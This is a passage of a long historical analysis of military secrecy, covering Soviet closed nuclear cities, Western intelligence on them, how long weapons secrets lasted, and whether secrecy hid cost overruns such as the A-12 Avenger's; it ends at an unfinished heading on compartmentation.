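The police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, on false charges in 1937. He led a team of fellow prisoners in Moscow that designed the bomber later known as the Tu-2, and he was freed in 1941. The police arrested Sergei Korolev, a rocket engineer, in 1938. He nearly died at a gold mine in the far northeast before joining Tupolev's prison bureau in 1940, and he was released in 1944.

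The Tu-2's success is poor evidence that prison made designers more productive, because the arrests had taken experienced people away from their work. Korolev lost much of two years to jail and hard labor. He and Tupolev both did most of their best-known work after their release. Korolev led the development of the first intercontinental ballistic missile and of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, both launched in 1957. The government kept his name secret until he died in 1966.

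### What the designers achieved

KB-11 tested the first Soviet atomic bomb in August 1949, a little over three years after its founding. The bomb closely followed an American design stolen by spies, but the designers soon developed hydrogen bombs of their own. By the late 1980s, the nuclear complex had about 150 institutes and facilities and more than a million employees.

The Soviet government duplicated some of the work. In 1954 it decided to build a second warhead laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, and staffed it with about a third of the specialists from Arzamas-16. Officials wanted to speed up the work, have each laboratory check the other's work, and make sure that one would survive a war. The two laboratories designed some warheads in parallel. Chelyabinsk-70 designed about 60 percent of the strategic warheads in service in 1997, according to Bukharin and colleagues.

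Duplication among the missile bureaus is harder to justify. In the 1970s, two rival bureaus developed the missiles known in the West as the SS-17 and SS-19 for much the same job, and the government deployed both. Political rivalry probably explains the duplication better than secrecy does, because the leaders who approved the missiles knew about both.

Civilian industry gained much less from this expertise than it might have. In 1988 the government told the nuclear complex to start making civilian products such as medical equipment, fiber optics and farm machinery, but the plan failed. Bukharin and colleagues list secrecy among the causes, along with too little investment, high costs and managers who did not understand the market. Secrecy had also helped keep those managers away from ordinary customers for decades.

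### The explosion at Kyshtym

On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the plutonium plant in what is now Ozersk. Its cooling system had failed, and the waste heated up and dried out until its salts exploded. Lappo and Polian report that the cloud rose a kilometer and spread as far as 350 kilometers. The explosion was chemical, though they call it nuclear.

The wind carried most of the cloud away from the closed city and over villages outside the fence. Officials moved about 1,100 people out within ten days and more than 9,000 others over the next year and a half, without telling them why. A regional newspaper said the glow in the sky was the northern lights.

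Plant workers had some idea of the danger. The villagers had neither that knowledge nor the closed city's privileges, and many kept eating contaminated food for months.

The accident takes its name from Kyshtym, a nearby town that did appear on maps. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in a British magazine in 1976, and some Western nuclear experts did not believe him. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989.

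### What Western intelligence learned

The West's early information came from German specialists. In October 1946 the Soviet Union took more than 2,000 of them from Germany, many with their families, to work on rockets, aircraft and other technology. Most went home during the 1950s, and British and American interrogators questioned them. They could describe where they had worked and the state of Soviet technology a few years earlier. But Soviet managers had kept the rocket engineers on an island in a lake, given them separate projects and told them little about the main program, so they knew almost nothing about Korolev's new missiles.

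Closed cities were hard to hide from aircraft and satellites. U-2 pilots photographed Tomsk-7 in 1957, and by the late 1960s the cameras on Corona satellites could show objects about six feet across. Bukharin and colleagues describe a typical nuclear city in these pictures as a large fenced area containing a compact modern town, with a railroad running to several isolated industrial sites. The fence, which helped keep spies out, also made the city easier for analysts to find.

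Analysts could readily identify reactors and uranium plants from their buildings, power lines and cooling systems. Warhead factories were harder to identify. Analysts had to look for special assembly rooms, storage bunkers and buildings that handled explosives, and even then they could not see a warhead's design.

The CIA needed an insider for that kind of detail. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute, approached the agency several times starting in 1977, partly out of anger at what Stalin's police had done to his wife's parents. From 1979 he photographed thousands of pages about the radars and weapons of the newest Soviet fighters. He often signed documents out of the First Department, took them home under his coat at lunchtime and returned them in the afternoon.

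For a few months, the institute made employees hand in their building passes when they borrowed secret papers, so Tolkachev could not take the papers out of the building. It dropped the rule after staff complained that they could not go shopping at lunch. The First Department also recorded everything he borrowed. The record could have exposed him, so the CIA forged a replacement with fewer entries.

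American officials valued Tolkachev's information at billions of dollars in saved research. Such estimates are very rough, as are those of the Soviet gains from William Bell's spying, but Tolkachev clearly gave the Air Force details that no satellite could have supplied. The KGB arrested him in 1985, after a former CIA trainee betrayed him, and he was executed the next year.

### Isolating a place and isolating information

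A closed city's main advantage was limiting contact between designers and foreigners, as Tolkachev's case shows. He could approach Americans in the street because he lived in Moscow, where the CIA had officers at the embassy. A designer in Arzamas-16 would have found this much harder because foreigners could not enter the city and he needed permission to leave. No comparable American agent inside Arzamas-16 is publicly known, though one may have existed.

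Physical isolation does little to limit what an insider knows. If everyone in a closed city could read everything, one disloyal resident could do enormous damage on a trip to Moscow. Arzamas-16 therefore restricted information as well, and many of its scientists did not know that their research had contributed to the bomb. The German rocket engineers are the best evidence that restricting information worked. They eventually went home and talked freely, but the Soviet Union lost little because the engineers had never learned its most important plans.

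Controls on information are cheaper than a new city and can protect work anywhere, but they depend on people following tedious rules every day. Tolkachev's institute dropped the right rule because it was inconvenient. The fence around a closed city is harder to ignore, but it doesn't hide reactors from satellites.

### The closed cities today

The privileges that had made isolation bearable disappeared in the 1990s. Nuclear specialists waited months for meager wages, and some went on strike. NTI's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* also reports attempts to steal and smuggle nuclear material. The fences remained, but the people behind them now had a much stronger reason to sell what they had. Many residents still wanted the fences, which they thought protected them from crime.

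Russia still uses both kinds of isolation. Moscow State University is in an open city, but in 2025 its staff faced secrecy checks on all their publications and speeches, according to T-invariant's *Don’t leave room 663* (2025). Scientists there had complained about a similar policy a decade earlier.

The official list of closed cities had 45 names in 2009 and still had 38 in 2019. Siddiqi attributes such changes to new administrative definitions rather than to physical changes in the towns. Sarov had an estimated 93,000 people in 2025, more than in 1999. Russian Life (2020) reported that relatives still can't visit whenever they like, and people from nearby villages who work in the city's shops and services enter on temporary passes and must leave by evening. The city has trouble attracting young people from Moscow, so the state nuclear company recruits from regional universities.

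## How long did the secrets last?

A weapons program has at least three secrets: that it exists, what the weapon can do and how to build it. They usually come out in that order, often years apart. The Pentagon admitted in 1988 that the F-117 existed, but kept the aircraft's exact radar cross section and the composition of its coating secret.

How long a secret lasted also depended on whom it was kept from. Both Washington and Moscow hid some programs from their own citizens for longer than they hid them from each other. Soviet radar operators tracked the U-2 in 1956, four years before Washington admitted to the flights. A U-2 pilot photographed Tomsk-7 in 1957, but Moscow did not acknowledge its closed cities until 1992.

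A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon on technology, guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average. It advised officials not to rely on secrecy for more than one year when the information was vital.

### The Glomar Explorer

In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying three nuclear missiles sank northwest of Hawaii. The Soviet navy searched for it and gave up, but the United States found the wreck more than three miles down. The CIA's recovery ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, arrived on July 4, 1974, disguised as Howard Hughes's seabed mining vessel. Soviet ships watched it for much of the next month without discovering its purpose, according to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*. The submarine broke apart on the way up, and the crew recovered only part of it.

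The cover story deceived the Soviet navy, but a burglary led to its exposure. In June 1974 thieves broke into the offices of Hughes's Summa Corporation and took a document that linked him and the ship to the CIA. The agency asked the FBI for help, and the FBI brought in the Los Angeles police. Their search attracted attention, and by the fall reporters had heard rumors. The CIA's director, William Colby, persuaded journalists to hold the story for a while. The *Los Angeles Times* published part of it on February 7, 1975, and Jack Anderson broadcast the rest on March 18. By late June a Soviet ship was guarding the site, and the White House canceled a second attempt.

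Unlike with the U-2, the American public learned this secret no later than the Soviet government did. The Ford administration refused to confirm or deny the reports, a reply now known as the "Glomar response." The CIA confirmed the mission in February 2010, about 35 years after the press exposed it, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Gone fishing*.

### Three generations of test aircraft

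The Air Force hid some experimental aircraft for longer than it hid the F-117. Northrop built a single Tacit Blue, a boxy plane meant to test whether a stealthy aircraft could watch the ground with radar. Its pilots made 135 flights between 1982 and 1985, all in daylight, and apparently no outsider spotted it. Northrop's staff called it the Whale, and an engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that when people asked about their whale pictures, they replied that the whale is a noble animal. The Las Vegas Sun's *Air Force lifts plane's secrecy* (1996) reported that the Air Force declassified the plane on April 30, 1996, more than 11 years after its last flight.

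Boeing's Bird of Prey, a small stealth aircraft, began as a project in 1992 and made 38 flights between 1996 and 1999. Boeing revealed it in October 2002 because its methods had become standard in the industry (Boeing, 2002). Even then, officials would not disclose where it had flown or who had designed it, though they gave its top speed. Many of its individual technologies were still classified, according to Sweetman's *Bird of Prey*.

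Tacit Blue and Bird of Prey were easier to hide than the F-117. Each project flew a single aircraft for about three years and never had to supply a squadron.

The demonstrators behind the F-47, a fighter the government announced in March 2025, grew out of a 2014 DARPA study and became public in stages. In September 2020 Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief, announced that a full-scale demonstrator had flown and had "broken a lot of records." Other senior officials declined to elaborate, according to Aviation Week's *The Nearly Decade-long Story That Led To NGAD Flight Demonstrator*. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Next-Generation Air Dominance Program* (2020) noted that the news surprised many observers, who had thought the program was too young to have built anything.

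On March 21, 2025, DARPA (2025) disclosed two aircraft, one from Boeing and one from Lockheed Martin. They had first flown in 2019 and 2022, and each had logged several hundred hours. According to The Aviationist's *Boeing and Lockheed Martin Each Flew an X-Plane in Preparation for NGAD* (2025), their location and status were still unclear, but they were probably based at Groom Lake.

### The hydrogen bomb article

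A government can also lose a secret when an outsider works it out. In January 1978 Howard Morland, a writer who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, asked a physics seminar at the University of Alabama whether anyone knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The United States had tested one in the early 1950s and still kept its design principle classified. A student from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where a factory made parts for the bombs, gave him a partial answer.

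Morland, who had no clearance, read encyclopedias and interviewed physicists. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, then gave him $500 for travel, and he took the public tours of six of the seven factories that made the components. An MIT professor told him that one of his early designs would not work. Later, a Manhattan Project veteran looked at an encyclopedia drawing and made a remark that helped Morland fit the pieces together, he recalled in a talk published by the Federation of American Scientists.

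The magazine sent Morland's drawings to the same professor, who passed them to the federal government. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, arguing that public facts can become secret when someone combines them in a dangerous enough way.

In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of the article. He explained in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) that it contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources. He doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from it, since that takes a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American test. Warren concluded that delaying other countries was worthwhile even if they would eventually succeed.

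The lawsuit then helped spread the information. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a relevant weapons report on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library, after officials had declassified it by mistake. Warren ruled in June that this error had not put the report in the public domain. He dismissed recent press articles as speculation, which readers trust less than official confirmation. But by going to court, the government had confirmed that Morland was close to the truth. Someone at the Naval Research Laboratory anonymously sent him a clipping that corrected part of his design.

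Other people tried to show that the secret was already out. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory listed published sources in a letter to a senator. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers then printed it, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Another newspaper published a letter from Charles Hansen, a private citizen, describing his own theory of the bomb. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979. Morland published a page of corrections a month later.

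Insiders gave Morland hints, so his success was not purely independent. Foreign governments' weapons programs are better evidence of independent discovery. The Defense Science Board pointed out in 1970 that neither Britain nor China was long delayed in developing hydrogen weapons, despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. The board argued that a sophisticated group can easily rediscover some kinds of technical information once it decides the effort is worthwhile. But rediscovery takes ability and persistence. The MIT professor had challenged his political science students for years to work out the bomb's principle, and none had succeeded.

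The task force thought secrecy was most useful for detailed drawings and special manufacturing methods. This fits the history of stealth, where the theory was public but the coatings were hard to copy.

Officials and experts can also lose track of what outsiders know. In 1999 Sam Cohen, a former nuclear weapons designer, accused a congressional committee of publishing a classified warhead design. He did not know that *U.S. News & World Report* had printed the same drawing four years earlier, according to Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Twenty Years After* (1999).

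### Ten secrets compared

In this table, a foreign gain means that a rival government learned something useful about the program, even if that was far from enough to copy it.

| Program | Start | First credible leak | Official disclosure | First known foreign gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet closed nuclear cities | 1946 | 1976 | 1992 | 1957 |
| Hydrogen bomb principle | Early 1950s | 1979 | 1979, in effect | By 1970 |
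| U-2 | 1954 | By 1960 | 1960 | 1956 |
| Corona | 1958 | Early 1960s | 1978 in part, 1995 | Early 1960s |
| A-12 | By 1960 | By early 1964 | 1964, in part | 1964 |
| Glomar Explorer | 1970 | February 1975 | 2010 | By June 1975 |
| F-117 | 1978 | By 1986 | 1988 | 1999 |
| Tacit Blue | By 1982 | None known | 1996 | None known |
| Bird of Prey | 1992 | None known | 2002 | None known |
| F-47 demonstrators | 2014 | None known | 2020 in part, 2025 | None known |

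Some of these dates are judgment calls. The 1976 leak about the closed cities is Zhores Medvedev's account of the Kyshtym explosion, and the foreign gain from the F-117 is the wreckage in Serbia.

In five of the ten cases, a rival learned something useful before the government told the public. The 1970 guess of five years is roughly right for the CIA's projects, but several Air Force programs stayed secret longer. The CIA flew its aircraft and satellites over or near rival countries, while the Air Force tested its planes at home.

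### A formula for leaks

Each person added to a secret program is another who might talk. Grimes (2016) turned this idea into a formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to argue that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon have collapsed.

Grimes assumed that each person has the same small chance, p, of exposing the secret in any year, whether on purpose or by accident. He also assumed that leaks are independent of each other and that a single leak is enough. For a group of N people, the probability that the secret is out after t years is:

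L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The expression 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one person leaks in a given year, but Grimes treats it as the expected number of leaks per year.

He estimated p from three scandals: the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. His estimates of p ranged from 4.09 to 245 in a million.

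If a program employs 500 people for ten years and p has its low value, the chance of a leak in one year is about 0.002. The expected number of leaks over ten years is then 0.02, and L is about 2 percent. With 20,000 people, the yearly chance is about 0.079 and L rises to 54 percent.

| People in the program | Leak within ten years, low p | Leak within ten years, high p |
|---|---:|---:|
| 500 | 2% | 68% |
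| 20,000 | 54% | Over 99.9% |

A small program with the high value of p is more likely to leak than a program 40 times its size with the low value. The formula is therefore little use for prediction unless p is known fairly well, and three cases are not enough to establish it. The surveillance program and the FBI scandal both lasted six years in Grimes's data, so the sixtyfold gap between their values of p comes entirely from his head counts. For the surveillance program he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, though he acknowledged that far fewer probably knew about it. He chose high head counts to keep his estimates of p low.

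In practice, one leak can also make others more likely. Once the *Los Angeles Times* had connected Hughes to the CIA, large numbers of journalists went to Long Beach, where the *Glomar Explorer* was preparing for its second mission. Compartmentation, however, limits what most employees could reveal, because they know only a fragment of the program.

A leak does not always end a secret. In the FBI case, the chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the scandal became public. People raised ethical questions about Tuskegee in the mid-1960s, but the study continued until 1972. Some Western experts dismissed Medvedev's account of Kyshtym.

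The formula leaves out discovery by outsiders, so it would not cover the radar operators who tracked the U-2. It also limits the expected number of leaks to one a year, which gives a group of any size at least a 37 percent chance of keeping its secret through the first year. A correction (Grimes, 2016) fixed the mathematics for groups whose size changes but did not affect the version for groups of constant size.

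### The programs missing from the count

Historians can measure how long a secret lasted only after it has come out, which makes secrecy look less durable than it is. Suppose an air force started ten secret programs in 2006. Four became public after five years, and the other six are still secret in 2026. An outsider who knows only about those four would conclude that secrets last five years on average. The average across all ten is already 14 years, and it will keep rising while any of the six remain secret.

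Undetected spying creates the opposite error. The table lists no known foreign gain for Tacit Blue, but it would not include a spy who copied the plans and was never caught. Secrets may therefore stay hidden from the public for longer than the known cases suggest, and from rival governments for less time.

Grimes acknowledged that using only exposed conspiracies might make his estimates of p too high. He thought his generous head counts probably outweighed this, but he had no data on secrets that people had kept.

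### Satellites, flight trackers and résumés

Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* argued in 2015 that secrets were coming out sooner than during the Cold War. Amateur astronomers around the world pooled their observations to track spy satellites. Contractors looking for their next job named classified programs on LinkedIn. Hackers had stolen the personnel records of 22 million federal employees and relatives. Anyone could publish files online without having to persuade a newspaper to print them.

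Attitudes had changed too. According to the essay, nobody its author had spoken to in the intelligence agencies considered Snowden a whistleblower, while a leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that more than 90 percent of employees there did. If that guess was roughly right, p could differ greatly between workplaces. But the argument is mainly about electronic surveillance, which affects ordinary people's phones and gives insiders a public reason to object. An engineer who knows how to make a stealth coating has less reason to disclose it.

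Commercial satellites have made sites harder to hide. A hobbyist can now buy pictures of Groom Lake and compare them over time to spot a new hangar.

Flight-tracking websites collect the position signals that aircraft broadcast, often through receivers in volunteers' homes. A secret plane can fly with its transmitter off, but the traffic that supports it is harder to hide. If these sites had existed in the 1980s, their users would probably have noticed the F-117 crews' charter flights to Tonopah within weeks.

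These tools mainly expose activity at a particular place. They reveal much less about what an aircraft can do, and almost nothing about how to build it. The F-47 demonstrators flew for hundreds of hours in the era of satellite photographs and flight trackers, yet the 2020 announcement still came as a surprise. If they did fly from Groom Lake, the base's remoteness and history of secret test flights would have helped conceal them. A new Arzamas-16 would be harder to hide, because anyone who bought the right satellite pictures could see it being built.

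## What waste and failure did secrecy hide?

The secrecy that hides a weapon from foreign spies also hides it from most auditors, budget analysts and members of Congress. In January 1991 the Pentagon canceled the A-12 Avenger II, a carrier-based stealth bomber unrelated to the CIA's A-12 spy plane, after paying about $2.7 billion. The plane never flew. The Navy had run it as a special access program from the start. Critics blamed secrecy for this and several other failures, but programs with public budgets often go wrong in similar ways.

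### How the budget hides secret money

The Pentagon publishes a budget that lists most of its programs by name and price. Officials carry secret money in it in several ways:

- One line of the research budget, "Classified Programs," gives a total and no details.
- Some programs have names that explain nothing. Maroni (1989), in *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget*, mentions an Air Force research program called BERNIE.
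- The money for a secret part, such as a guidance system, can sit inside the budget of an otherwise unclassified aircraft.
- The Air Force's budget includes "pass-through" money that goes to other agencies, much of it for secret intelligence programs.

The committees that write the defense bills put the details in classified annexes.

The Pentagon requested $58.7 billion for the "Classified Programs" line in fiscal 2027, up from $37.2 billion the year before, according to the *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) from the Department of War, the Defense Department's secondary name. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the whole research request at $343.7 billion, so the classified line is about 17 percent of it.

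Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* gives an estimate that covers more than research, but only for the Air Force and the Space Force. It puts their classified requests at $74.3 billion for 2027, up from $54.6 billion in 2026. The Space Force's share would nearly triple to $17.3 billion. Adding this estimate to the research line would probably count some money twice, and the $52.3 billion of pass-through money may also overlap with the estimate.

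Both figures include ordinary classified work and omit any special access spending inside open programs, so neither measures spending on special access programs alone. The Pentagon does not publish that total.

In 1986 the two leaders of the House Armed Services Committee, Les Aspin and William Dickinson, argued that the Pentagon could declassify 70 percent of the money under special access controls without harm. Pentagon officials replied that a rival might learn from even a total spending figure which field of research the United States was concentrating on. That concern is reasonable for a program whose existence is secret but, as Maroni pointed out, much weaker for a bomber that everyone knows about.

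### The A-12's fixed-price contract

In 1984 the Pentagon told the Navy to replace the A-6 Intruder, its main all-weather attack plane, within ten years. In January 1988 the Navy chose McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the replacement, the A-12. The companies agreed to build eight test aircraft and fly the first in June 1990.

According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the contract set a target price of $4.379 billion, with $3.981 billion for costs and $398 million for profit. If costs rose above the target, the Navy and the companies would share the increase until the price reached a ceiling of $4.777 billion. The companies would pay for everything beyond that.

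Navy officials wanted the ceiling to control costs, but it also gave the companies a reason to hide bad news. Each month, the Navy paid them up to 80 percent of their allowable costs. Once anyone forecast that the total would exceed the ceiling, the government had to cut those payments. It did not do so until September 1990, when it reduced them to 90.4 percent of the usual amount. Auditors found that it had already overpaid by $227 million because the companies' forecasts were too low.

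The aircraft was also difficult to build. Neither company had enough experience with the advanced composite materials the A-12 needed, and the plane ended up about 8,000 pounds overweight. The schedule allowed nine months from design to assembly, when 14 was normal. The partners were also competing with each other to build an Air Force fighter. A Pentagon analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) said they would not share technologies that could have helped the A-12.

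### Four warnings

Analysts saw the cost problem almost a year before the companies admitted it.

| Date | Who gave the warning | Forecast above the ceiling | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | $200 million | The program manager reported a lower figure |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff | $500 million | Senior officials objected, and the staff withdrew the draft |
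| March 1990 | Gary Christle, a Pentagon cost expert | At least $1 billion | The under secretary for acquisition doubted it |
| June 1990 | The companies | More than they could absorb | The Navy opened an inquiry |

Christle's office routinely checked the costs of large defense contracts, but security rules had denied it access to the A-12. In December 1989 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft, and on March 26, 1990, the office gained access. Wayne Abba, who worked there at the time, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that the first analyst to see the data told Christle the same day that the contract was a disaster. Within about a day, Christle had confirmed the finding by comparing the A-12 with earlier aircraft at the same stage.

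This analysis required no special knowledge of stealth. Cost analysts divide the planned cost of the work a company has finished by the amount it has actually spent. By late 1990 this ratio was 0.71 for the A-12, so each dollar had bought 71 cents' worth of planned work. If the companies had continued at that rate, the total would have been roughly:

$3.98 billion / 0.71 = $5.6 billion

That is more than $800 million above the ceiling. The real total would probably have been higher, because the hardest work was still to come.

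### Who was not told

John Betti, the under secretary for acquisition, heard Christle's estimate on April 4 and called the heads of both companies on April 13. General Dynamics said it might exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million, which the companies could absorb, and McDonnell Douglas said it would stay within the ceiling. Betti reported their views to Cheney but left out his own staff's conclusion. He later explained that he saw Christle as "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new to the program only because he had not been allowed to see it, so secrecy had weakened his warning as well as delayed it.

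Staff mentioned the $1 billion estimate at a briefing Cheney attended on April 5, but did not present it as urgent. Gerald Cann, the Navy's top acquisition official, heard the figure on April 18, when Christle used the A-12 as an example of his method. Cann asked to learn more about the method. On April 26 Cheney told Congress that the program would continue, but he cut the planned purchase from 858 aircraft to 620.

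In early May the companies told the program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, that they would very likely exceed the ceiling. Elberfeld wanted to brief Cann, but his superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, did not want to bring Cann a problem without a solution. Elberfeld kept quiet when they met Cann to discuss buying the first production aircraft. On May 31 the Navy ordered six for $1.198 billion. The next day the companies announced that they would miss the schedule, exceed the ceiling and fail to meet some of the specifications.

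Investors received conflicting information too. For the quarter ending that June, General Dynamics reported a $450 million loss on the A-12 and McDonnell Douglas reported none. McDonnell Douglas had counted on future savings and on money from claims it had not yet submitted to the government. The Department of Defense Inspector General thought the company should have reported the likely loss.

### The Navy's inquiry

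Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, led the Navy's internal inquiry and reported in November 1990 that the companies' cost systems had worked and the data showed the problem clearly, but managers had not acted on it. The Navy forced one admiral to retire and reassigned another, along with Elberfeld. Betti resigned in December after the inspector general criticized him for accepting the companies' assurances too readily. Abba, who admired Betti, thought this unfair because Betti had done more than his predecessors to make the Pentagon take cost seriously.

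Secrecy had also obstructed independent reviewers more directly. In January 1990 a team of Pentagon cost analysts visited the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth and had to hand their notes to the company for a security check before leaving. One set disappeared, and the company then concluded that it had contained nothing classified. The inspector general questioned any procedure that let a contractor control the work of its own reviewers.

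These findings show that secrecy played a limited part in the failure. If Christle's office had seen the data in July 1989, its warning could have come about eight months sooner. But the Navy's own analyst and the comptroller's staff had enough access to spot the overrun, and their superiors dismissed their conclusions. Even after Christle's warning, the Navy went ahead with the $1.198 billion order. The contract and their own ambitions gave the program's managers reasons to be optimistic, and secrecy reduced the number of people who could contradict them.

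### Cancellation and 23 years in court

By December 1990, estimates of the A-12's development cost differed widely. The companies estimated $5.4 billion and the Navy $7.5 billion. The Pentagon's independent cost group estimated $10.6 billion, including the government's own costs, and said the figure could exceed $17 billion on more pessimistic assumptions.

On January 5, 1991, the Navy secretary asked Cheney for more money to save the program. Cheney refused, partly because his staff could not tell him how much it would need. Two days later the Navy terminated the contract for default, holding the companies responsible. The Navy had paid $1.33 billion for design and management reviews and $1.35 billion toward unfinished work, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation*. It demanded the $1.35 billion back.

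The companies sued that June. They argued, among other things, that the government had withheld what it already knew about building stealth aircraft. The government said that trying this claim in court would expose state secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the courts could not decide the issue and should leave both sides where they stood. The companies settled in 2014 by giving the Navy aircraft and shipbuilding credits worth about $400 million. No court established whether sharing secrets from earlier stealth programs would have saved the A-12.

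### A missile that cost three times as much

The Tri-Service Standoff Attack Missile (TSSAM) was a stealthy cruise missile that Northrop began developing in 1986 for the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Pentagon first expected to pay $8.9 billion for the program and buy 9,050 missiles. By 1994 it expected to pay $13.7 billion for 4,156, according to GAO's *Missile Development* (1995). The production cost of each missile had risen from $728,000 to more than $2 million.

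Only 13 of 22 test flights succeeded. Some missiles failed because of faults as simple as a loose screw or a pinched wire. Defense Secretary William Perry announced the cancellation in December 1994.

Outside engineers had little opportunity to question the missile's design because the government published only limited information about it. But GAO auditors wrote a classified report in 1993, published a summary, and advised the Pentagon to delay production until the missile had passed harder tests. Congress still approved $160.9 million to prepare for production.

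Secrecy is a weak explanation for TSSAM's problems. Program officials said the missile succeeded in tests about as often as other cruise missiles at the same stage, although it had to meet a higher reliability standard. Northrop told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that its losses were due to the fixed-price contract.

### Opening the B-2's budget

For years, the Air Force acknowledged that the B-2 stealth bomber existed but did not publish its price. In 1987 Congress pressed the Pentagon to release basic cost information on the B-2 and two other secret programs. The Air Force published an estimate of $516 million per aircraft in December 1988 and raised it to $532 million six months later. At that price, the planned fleet of 132 would cost about $70 billion.

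Most members of Congress could now openly debate whether the B-2 bomber was worth the money. The end of the Cold War removed much of the case for a large fleet, and the government eventually bought only 21. Each cost about $2 billion, including development. Much of the increase in cost per aircraft came from dividing the development bill among fewer aircraft than planned, so it is poor evidence that secrecy had hidden an enormous overrun. Secrecy's clearest effect was to delay the public debate until the Air Force had spent billions.

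### Timber Wind and Yellow Fruit

The nuclear-powered Timber Wind rocket was meant to lift large weapons into space for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's missile defense program. The Federation of American Scientists exposed the project in 1991, hoping to stop it, according to Time's *Star Wars Does It Again*.

Timber Wind was a secret program to develop a nuclear rocket. Such a rocket could endanger people far from the launch site, but only those on the program's access list could discuss it. The list was long, and it included Stewart Nozette, a scientist with access to more than 20 special access programs who later tried to sell secrets to an FBI agent posing as an Israeli spy. But the program had no independent critics. In 1992 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that officials had not adequately justified its special access status. The project shows how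 special access rules can protect a doubtful idea from debate, though the government might have abandoned the rocket anyway because of cost or safety.

In the early 1980s, a secret Army unit called Yellow Fruit used a front company near Washington to provide security and cover for other secret operations. In 1983 an employee, William Golden, reported that officers seemed to be misusing the unit's money. The Army closed the unit and prosecuted several officers, partly in secret. Ordinary finance staff could not easily check spending that the Army had deliberately disguised, so the discovery depended on an insider willing to report it.

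Inspectors had trouble reaching many other secret programs. In 1988 GAO found that the Pentagon could not determine how many special access programs it had. In 1987 Pentagon investigators had reviewed 101 programs at 607 contractor sites. According to the House Armed Services Committee, the investigators found that a quarter of the contractors' special access operations had never received a security inspection and another quarter had received only one. The committee said the investigators also found a "significant number" of programs that were illegitimate or unknown to the people who were supposed to police them. A Pentagon official called that claim "completely wrong," but the defense secretary approved 40 of 42 reforms that a review panel then proposed.

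### Do secret programs perform worse?

In the most relevant study, GAO compared special access weapons programs with others on cost, delay and performance in 1992. The original report is classified. The summary of GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) emphasizes that the Pentagon had strengthened its oversight, which matters for judging later programs but does not show which group performed better.

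Three years earlier, Maroni had cautiously concluded that higher classification neither guaranteed good management nor promoted waste. The public could not check supporters' claims that black programs were the Pentagon's most efficient or critics' claims that they were its worst managed. A presidential commission led by David Packard, a former deputy secretary of defense, had generally praised how officials ran special access programs but noted exceptions.

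Individual programs point in both directions. The table compares early cost estimates or agreed prices with later figures.

| Program | Budget | What the figure covers | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---:|
| U-2 | Secret | Aircraft without engines or cameras | −16% |
| F-117 | Secret | Development | +53% |
| A-12 Avenger II | Secret | Development, Navy's last estimate | +71% |
| TSSAM | Secret | Development | +122% |
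| Sentinel | Open | Whole program, as of 2024 | +81% |

The public budget for Sentinel, the Air Force's new land-based nuclear missile, let outsiders follow the program's problems but did not prevent them. In 2026 the Pentagon was restructuring the program and preparing a new cost estimate, according to the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*.

These five cases cannot establish an average because they cover different stages of work and the figures are not adjusted for inflation. People also hear more about a secret program once it has become a scandal. A better study would compare secret programs with open ones that began at about the same time, used similar technology and had the same type of contract. Otherwise, researchers could blame secrecy for problems caused by the difficulty of building something new.

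GAO's *Defense Weapons Systems Acquisition* cites both the Advanced Cruise Missile, which was developed in secret, and the Apache helicopter, an open program, as examples of costly production and support problems. GAO also argued that cost growth is built into weapons programs because sponsors have little reason to give honest estimates that might get their programs canceled. Sponsors of secret programs have the same incentive, and fewer people can challenge their estimates.

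In 1991, soon after the A-12 was cancelled, the House Armed Services Committee said that the special access system was "adversely affecting the national security it is intended to support." The Federation of American Scientists (2013) said that such complaints had become less common, partly because the Pentagon had standardized how it ran the programs. It also said that it was impossible to tell whether the programs had become more successful.

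## Does compartmentation slow the work or speed it up?

Supporters of black programs say that secrecy lets engineers work quickly, while critics say that compartmentation slows them down by keeping colleagues apart. The U-2 and the A-12 Avenger were both secret, but Lockheed delivered the U-2 under budget and the Navy canceled the A-12 before it flew.

The disagreement comes partly from confusing two kinds of barrier. One keeps outsiders away from the whole team, while the other divides the program into compartments that keep team members from seeing each other's work. Kelly Johnson's Skunk Works is mainly evidence about the first kind, and the Manhattan Project is better evidence about the second.

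### Kelly Johnson's rules

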